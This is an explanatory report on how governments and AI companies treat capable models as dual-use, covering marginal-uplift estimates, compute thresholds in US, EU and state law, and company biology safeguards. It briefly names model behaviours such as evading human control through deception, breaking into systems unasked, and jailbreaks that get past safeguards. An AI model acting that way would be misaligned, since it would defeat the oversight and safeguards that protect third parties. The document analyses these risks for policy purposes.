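# Why Useful AI Models Are Treated as Dangerous: Dual-Use Risk in Government and Company Policy

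## What dual-use means and how a useful model can also be a hazard

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, so its user's intentions cannot be judged from the technology alone. The term comes from arms control, where it covers goods with both civil and military buyers, such as lasers and aircraft electronics. Biologists and their regulators later adopted it for research whose results could help someone make a weapon. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have also applied it to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. These models write software, help with biology and solve mathematical problems, and developers market them for those skills. The same skills have led developers to withhold some models and governments to ask to examine others before release.

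The case for restricting a model on these grounds is easy to state but harder to apply. It depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could do anyway, and on how much good is lost when fewer people can use it. Nobody has measured either one well.

### From export control to the laboratory

Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, traced the exact term "dual-use" to a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction, which already treated the idea as familiar. US export rules now define a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction (Bureau of Industry and Security, *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*). The same rules also cover purely civilian items. The European Union's definition expressly includes software and technology along with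 physical goods (EUR-Lex, *Dual-use export controls*).

About forty states coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), aims to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods. The members keep a common list, last amended in December 2025, and each applies it through its own national policy. To qualify for the list, an item must be a major or key element of some military capability. Under the Arrangement's selection criteria, members also consider whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the group, whether members can effectively control its export, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another control regime already covers it. A laser above a stated power does well on these criteria, since an official can check its power on a data sheet and a customs officer can stop the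 shipment.

In the life sciences, the worry is about knowledge, which border controls cannot stop. This worry is older than the policy. *One Study, Two Paths* recounts that Leó Szilárd, who discovered the nuclear chain reaction, discussed with other physicists whether to keep their results secret. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* points to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council as the sign that security policy was shifting its focus from dangerous technologies to research itself. The US government's 2012 definition of dual-use research of concern appears in the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. It covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply, with broad consequences for health, agriculture,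 the environment or national security. In practice, the policies of 2012 and 2014 applied only to 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment.

In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced that line of policy with one for "stopping high-risk life sciences research". The new policy drops the list of agents and uses criteria based on outcomes, such as whether an experiment would make a pathogen spread more easily or weaken a vaccine's protection against it. Its limits matter for AI because a federally funded scientist may still use software to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

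Writers on AI have borrowed from both traditions. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, compared the civil-military meaning with the life-science one and chose the latter for language models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the civil-military meaning, comparing the models that a new executive order singles out for their cyber skill with the sensors and lasers on the Wassenaar list. Neither meaning fits AI perfectly. A model is a product that a company sells, like a laser, but it mostly supplies knowledge and skilled work, and the attacker policymakers fear may be a criminal or a lone extremist rather than an army. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) still found no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens write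 about quantum technology, but their warning applies well beyond it: describing a technology as "dual-use" does not establish whether a particular use is right or wrong.

### One set of skills for every user

A general-purpose model is distinctive because nobody has to build its dangerous capabilities separately. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, says that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic withheld from the public, can find and exploit software flaws because of its general skill at coding and reasoning. A developer who trains a model to program better therefore tends to make it better at attacking software too, and cannot easily train one skill without the other.

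A request also doesn't reveal who is asking. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give the example of a user asking for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. A criminal would ask that, and so would a security consultant hired by the network's owner to test it. The right answer depends on context that the developer often lacks. Biology has the same problem. Researchers who make a live vaccine must first grow the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

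A much narrower program shows how small a change can turn a useful tool into a hazard. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a machine-learning tool that proposes new drug molecules and normally penalises those likely to be toxic, and reversed the penalty. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell, who retell the case, point out that a design harms nobody until someone makes the substance and spreads it. They also note that the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so restricting access to their copy would not have stopped a determined person from rebuilding it.

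### The argument for restriction

Put as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. The skills that make the model useful also serve harmful ends.
2. The possible harm is severe and falls on third parties, people who had no say in the model's release or use.
3. The model gives attackers something they could not otherwise get.
4. Safeguards and other defences do not remove the added risk.

Therefore the developer or the government should restrict access to the model.

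The first premise is nearly always true but proves little, since it is also true of chemistry textbooks. The second premise explains why the matter cannot be left to the buyer and seller. If a customer uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients are harmed, and neither the buyer nor the seller has accounted for that harm in the price.

Most of the dispute is over the third premise. A model's marginal uplift is how much it adds to a malicious user's chance of success, beyond the tools that person could already use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out a six-step method based on the closely related idea of marginal risk: naming the threat, describing the risk that exists without the model, describing the existing defences, showing what the model adds, asking how easily defenders could adapt, and stating the uncertainties. In the paper's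 biological example, language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet, and two studies of the time found that the models did not significantly improve on it. That finding was about the models of early 2024, and models have changed since. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could offer a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

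Safeguards, in the fourth premise, are measures that limit misuse of a model: training it to refuse, monitoring its use, and checking who may have access. The other defences lie outside the model and include software patches, spam filters, police work, and chemical suppliers who screen their orders. Anderljung and Hazell observe that societies mostly deal with deliberate harm after someone has misused a tool, by limiting the damage and punishing the culprit. They see good reasons for this, since by then people know what the person did with the tool, while restricting the tool itself is blunter. They accept restrictions where later measures fall short, the harm is large, and the restriction can be aimed fairly precisely. Their example is nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that states try to limit access to them.

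Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because they could all hold for a model that prevents ten deaths for every one it causes. The argument also needs the premise that the harm a restriction prevents outweighs the benefit it takes away. Anderljung and Hazell call this balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Some of the lost benefit is itself protection, since defenders who cannot use the model will miss flaws it would have found, and outside researchers who cannot study the model will miss its faults.

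### Calculating the added harm

The third premise can be put in numbers with a short formula:

added expected harm = number of would-be attackers × rise in their chance of success × harm per success

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, a successful attack does $10 billion of damage, and a new model raises each attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. Over 100 attempts, that increase of 0.2 percentage points adds an expected 0.2 successful attacks a year, or $2 billion in expected harm. If free tools already gave these attackers a 0.28% chance, the total danger with the model would be the same, but the model would add only 0.02 percentage points, or $0.2 billion in expected harm a year.

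A model can have such an effect without being good at everything. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, and multiplies their chances together. Three stages at 10% each give the 0.1% in the example, and raising one to 30% gives 0.3%. But if one stage, such as producing a pathogen in quantity, remains close to impossible, the overall chance stays close to zero however good the advice on the other stages becomes.

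The short formula holds the number of attackers and the damage per attack constant, but a capable model may change both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore distinguishes among a higher chance of success, a larger number of attacks, and an ability to target richer, better-defended victims. If the invented model also attracted 50 new attackers, the added harm would be $3.5 billion instead of $2 billion. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the chance of success also depends on how long a novice keeps trying, so a safeguard can reduce the expected harm just by making dangerous answers slow to extract.

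The choice of baseline can decide the result. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with older technology, closed models or some other reference point. Imagine ten models released one after another, each raising the chance of success by 0.02 percentage points. Measured against its predecessor, each adds $0.2 billion in expected harm, which a developer might reasonably call small. Together they add the full $2 billion. If a company compares its model with a rival's and a government compares it with a world without AI, both can be right about uplift and still disagree about whether to release it.

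Real estimates are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from worldwide losses of about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that for a model able to carry out a whole network intrusion, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require controls that cut exposure to about 1.5% of what open public access allows. Their inputs are illustrative guesses, and they present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test, not as something any company has achieved. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a number. Experience will also be slow to correct such estimates. In the invented example, about three years in four would pass without a successful attack even if attackers had the model, so a year or two without one would be weak evidence that the fear was exaggerated.

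The calculation must also include the model's benefits. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that honest users gain $5 billion a year from the model. Withdrawing it to prevent $2 billion of harm would lose more than it saved. A filter that stops 90% of the added harm and removes 9% of the benefit would be worthwhile, since it prevents $1.8 billion of harm and costs honest users $0.45 billion. If free tools already offer the 0.28% chance, the same filter prevents only $0.18 billion of harm, which is less than it costs. Anderljung and Hazell make this comparison by multiplying two ratios: the harm of the misuses to the value of the uses, and the restriction's effect on misuse to its effect on use. A product above 1 favours the filter. Counting only the added harm, the product is 4 without the free tools and 0.4 with them.

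### Misuse and misbehaviour

All of this assumes a person with a harmful aim. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and models that act against their instructions, such as by breaking into a system the user never asked them to touch. Without an attacker, the formula's first term is zero, so the calculated harm is zero whatever the real danger. The remedies also differ, because checking users' identities does not stop a model from misbehaving for an honest user.

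In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish misuse, accidents and loss of control. They leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that letting anyone download a model increases that risk. The 2023 US definition of a "dual-use foundation model", by contrast, grouped evasion of human control with help with weapons and cyberattacks. This makes some sense, because a model that can break into networks on request also has the skill to do so unasked. But the dual-use argument does not establish whether it would, which depends on how the model tends to behave.

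### Five questions

Three of the Wassenaar criteria apply to AI models with little change: availability elsewhere, effective control and clear specification. Together with authority and the trade-off between harm and benefit, they make five questions to ask about any decision to restrict a model.

1. **Which skill did the test measure?** Finding a flaw in a program is a different feat from breaking into a defended network, and the amount of computing power that went into training is not a skill at all.
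2. **What does the model add to tools already available?** The answer depends on the baseline, and it can go out of date as soon as a competitor releases something similar.
3. **Can anyone separate the harmful uses from the useful ones?** Where the requests look alike, a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also turn away many honest users.
4. **Can the restriction hold?** It may fail because users find a way past the safeguards, because someone copies the model, or because another country's developers offer an equivalent.
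5. **Who decides, and by what rule?** A company may apply its own written policy and a government may apply a statute, an export rule or a classified test, and these differ in whether outsiders can check the decision or appeal against it.

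## Thresholds based on computing power: the 2023 US order, the EU AI Act and US state laws

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave US policy a category for AI models that are both useful and dangerous, the "dual-use foundation model" (a foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks). The order's definition describes dangerous capabilities, but who had to report to the government depended on how much computation was used to train a model. The European Union, California and New York have since written laws that also use training computation as a substitute for dangerous capabilities.

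### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

The definition in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) first sets conditions on size and generality. The developer must have trained the model on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns without human labels by predicting parts of the data. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and must be applicable across a wide range of contexts. These conditions exclude chess programs and small specialised tools. Only the last condition concerns danger. The model must perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

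The order gives three examples of such a risk:

- The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.
- It permits the evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation.

The weapons example is about marginal uplift, since lowering a barrier implies a comparison with what was possible before, but the order doesn't specify a baseline. The cyber example makes no comparison, so a model could meet it even if attackers already had equally good tools.

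In 2023 these dangers were still largely a forecast. In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of expert notes from the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre called the three dangers "somewhat speculative", though he saw early signs of them in the best models. The cyber example has moved from forecast to reality fastest. Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws, matches that example's wording almost exactly.

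The definition also counted models whose developers supplied safeguards against the dangerous uses. Scharre explained that companies' trained refusals are easy to train away, and that modifying a foundation model can cost a few hundred dollars, while training one can cost tens of millions. His reasoning is strongest for models that anyone can download or steal, and weaker for a model that stays on the company's servers, where outsiders cannot freely retrain it. The definition also put developers with excellent filters in the same category as developers with none. That would be hard to defend in a rule that banned models, but it makes more sense in a reporting rule, because the government could hardly judge the safeguards of a model it didn't know about.

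### The duties and the 10^26 line

The order used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, or intending to, had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs. They also had to disclose who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they guarded the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Until a federal standards agency wrote guidance for such tests, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

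The reporting duties could not work if companies first had to determine whether a planned model would be dangerous, so the order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second.

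Scharre wrote that officials had chosen the 10^26 threshold to cover future models but no existing ones. According to leaked information, OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. The computation used for large models was doubling roughly every ten months, and at that pace developers would reach the threshold in about two years.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a specialised model can be dangerous even when it is small. Tim Fist, another of the CNAS experts, thought this sensible and cited the MegaSyn experiment, in which a drug-design program proposed toxins. But MegaSyn designed small molecules and did not work mainly with biological sequences, so the lower threshold probably would not have covered it.

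Crossing either threshold triggered reporting requirements, but companies did not need approval to release a model. Scharre pointed out that the order left open what would happen if the government found a company's safety measures inadequate. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

### Estimating a training run

Testers can measure a model's skill only once the model exists, and they may disagree about what the results mean. The computation used in training is easier to estimate in advance, because a developer has to reserve chips and time before a large run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate passes the legal threshold. The Commission also likes the measure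 because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number.

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For many large language models, the guidelines give this approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

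Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10^25 but below the American one of 10^26. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

Under the 2023 order, a model could meet every part of the definition, including the part about dangerous capabilities, and still fall far below the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. By the same formula, a model with 50 billion parameters was large enough for the definition but would have needed about 330 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. The largest training set among the Commission's worked examples has 36 trillion tokens.

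Developers can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, training the model that used 2.4 × 10^25 operations would take about four weeks. Since the two methods use different records, an inspector could check one against the other.

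Even so, the number is open to dispute when a model is near a threshold. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. That wouldn't matter for the smaller model in the example, but the larger one could fall anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26, on either side of the American threshold. The formula also assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them would overstate the total.

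The European guidelines also specify which computation counts toward the threshold. A developer who generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. Computation used for failed experiments that only added to the staff's knowledge, or for testing the finished model, does not count.

### The European presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a category similar to the American one for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". This risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely, seriously affecting public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks, as the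 2023 US order did, and adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

A model falls into the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer can contest this when it notifies the Commission, by submitting benchmark results and details of the model's design. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards do not exempt a model, because the Commission considers that it still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. The American definition treated safeguards the same way, but the European classification has greater consequences because it brings continuing duties.

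The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output. After six months, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

This test of capability is relative, which is awkward for a law about danger. The European Commission expects the bar to rise as models improve and does not tie it to a fixed level of skill. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 might therefore fall out of the category by 2028 while remaining just as helpful to that person. The older model would add little to the risk by then only if attackers could also use the newer models, which may have much better safeguards.

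Developers in the category must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most do this by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply. Companies that follow the chapter must define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, test each model against those levels, and prepare a report on the model for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, before release. The computing power used to train a model therefore brings it under these rules, and tests of its capabilities then affect what the company must do. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. Those that have not must show that they comply by other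 adequate means.

These duties carried no penalties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, access a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to start with technical talks and use these powers if talks fail. A law passed in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models and the power to fine already apply.

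The Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents. The same newsletter covers an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about their computation and test results. The lack of that capacity is a serious gap, because even an easily checked computation figure does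 little good if nobody checks it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate for the work.

### California and New York

After the federal government dropped its reporting rule, states adopted the 10^26 threshold. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. On 29 September 2025 he signed its less strict successor, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law mainly requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. It also protects employee whistleblowers.

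New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, reached its final form on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the act uses the same two thresholds as California. Anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", and one with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer", which must publish safety protocols. The revenue test spares small companies requirements they might struggle to meet, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, since a start-up's model can be as capable as a large company's.

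New York defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. These are the same dangers named in the 2023 order, which is no longer in force, except that the cyber item now covers a model acting without human oversight, whereas the 2023 wording covered models that enable attacks in general.

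New York's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information already available to the public, such as the contents of a textbook, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. This amounts to a legal test of marginal uplift, which the 2023 definition lacked.

New York gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. California's civil penalties go up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, so a single maximum penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that counts as "large". In the EU, the maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million.

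### Federal attempts to override the states

The technology industry and the Trump administration prefer one national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the main attempts to get one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, the president signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House released a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

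Political pressure has been more effective than law so far. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that also used the 10^26 threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

Only Congress could settle the matter by statute, and as of early December 2026 it has not done so. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would itself apply only to developers who train models above 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are central to the California and New York laws. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline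 that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, so a federal law that overrides the state rules looks less likely than it did in the summer.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois, which now also has a frontier AI law, let developers meet certain state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards.

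### How well computation tracks danger

The European Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The measure can fail in at least three ways, each of which lets a capable model stay below the threshold.

Better algorithms can bring a model under a fixed threshold without making it less capable. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the computation needed for a given level of skill every year. A developer who needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP today would need 7.5 × 10^24 four years later, which is below even the European threshold.

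Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is faster still. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, including 100 billion generated by the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the 100 billion tokens adds about 0.2 × 10^24, which the European rules count if the data are private. The total is a fifth of the European threshold, because the guidelines exclude the 1.2 × 10^26 used to train the larger model. New York lawmakers had seen this problem, and the version of their law signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). Mondaq reports that the definition in the final law uses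 only the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The third problem is that training thresholds don't count the computation spent when someone uses the model. A model can solve harder problems if it works longer or tries many times and keeps the best answer. If a user lets the 400-billion-parameter model write 10 million tokens while it looks for a way into a network, that takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, a three-millionth of the computation used in training, but it may determine whether the attack works.

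A fixed threshold also covers too many models as computing gets cheaper. The EU chose 10^25 to cover the most advanced models, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described as the work of "a handful of companies". In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold a year earlier, to spare their own companies. The law requires the Commission to adjust the number when necessary, but it was still 10^25 in the text of the European Commission's *Article 51* as of 27 July 2026. Raising it would relieve companies whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would also exempt more of the efficient and distilled models, so no single number can solve both problems.

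Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are meant to select models for closer review, not to measure danger, and that the review decides what happens next. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, at least in Europe, where a developer can rebut the presumption. It is less convincing for dangerous models that fall below a threshold, because the threshold doesn't trigger a review of them. In Europe, the Commission can partly remedy this by designating smaller models, but only if someone notices them. Thresholds based on tested skill, which AI companies use for biology and Executive Order 14409 uses for cyberattacks, avoid the problem, but only for models that somebody tests.

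The reply is weaker in California and New York, because neither state tests the models that cross 10^26. The developer does the testing, under a framework that it writes and must publish. The threshold therefore determines who must publish, and the quality of the closer look depends mostly on the company. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and that may well be true.

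## Biology thresholds at AI companies and the evidence behind them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds and test their models against them. Biology was the first field in which such a threshold changed how a company released a model. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 each added protections against biological misuse to a new model, although neither had shown that the model could give an attacker serious help. Researchers have since run larger studies of how much these models help people, and the results differ greatly between computer and laboratory work.

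### What the companies count as dangerous

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

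Once a model crosses CB-1, Anthropic applies a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. They also include exemptions for trusted users, a continual search for jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) and security against theft of the model's weights. For CB-2, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers.

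Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and some of its promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but crossing a biological threshold now leads to safeguards and a published argument about risk, with no general promise to stop.

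OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the company's current framework in April 2025. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. It reaches the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process through connected equipment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying a High model, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

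Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This is close to a calculation of expected harm because it considers the consequences as well as the skill. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April update, kept the general scheme and, according to the company, added "tracked capability levels" in some fields. When a model reaches a critical level, the company must write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, a corporate governance body must approve that case before general release.

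OpenAI's definition compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. These fixed dates stop the companies from treating each new model as a small step beyond the last. But Anthropic also allows itself to argue that a release adds little to the risk from other companies' models, a baseline that moves as those models improve. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve.

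Each company runs the tests, or chooses who does, and judges the results. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises DeepMind for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI for not making clear how much assurance its safeguards must provide. Both criticisms are fair and also apply to Anthropic, where the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final decision.

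### Two decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Its policy at the time allowed it to release a model under ordinary protections if the model's skills were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore needed the stronger protections once it lost confidence that Opus 4 was safely below the thresholds, even if it had not found the model dangerous. It made what it called a "precautionary decision" because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

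Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its usual protections switched off. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that people with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer of the errors that expert graders considered important. In an earlier experiment, in 2024, Anthropic tested performance on basic laboratory procedures and found no evidence that Claude improved it.

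*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta et al., 2026) lists the planning trial's results as 2.53 times the control group's score for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios compare scores on written plans. They don't measure how much more likely an attack is to succeed, because a plan with one fatal mistake can still score well. The samples were also very small, about eight to ten people, so part of the difference between the two models could easily have been luck. Anthropic released both models on the same day but gave Sonnet 4 only its ordinary protections, so the difference had consequences.

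On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the company first needed to meet it.

OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses websites and runs software for a user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards. The company defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Anthropic had also chosen to act before it had such evidence.

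### Acting on a risk that nobody can rule out

"We cannot rule it out" describes the state of the evidence and is consistent with either a 2% or a 60% chance of danger. It therefore cannot justify a safeguard until someone also considers the safeguard's downsides.

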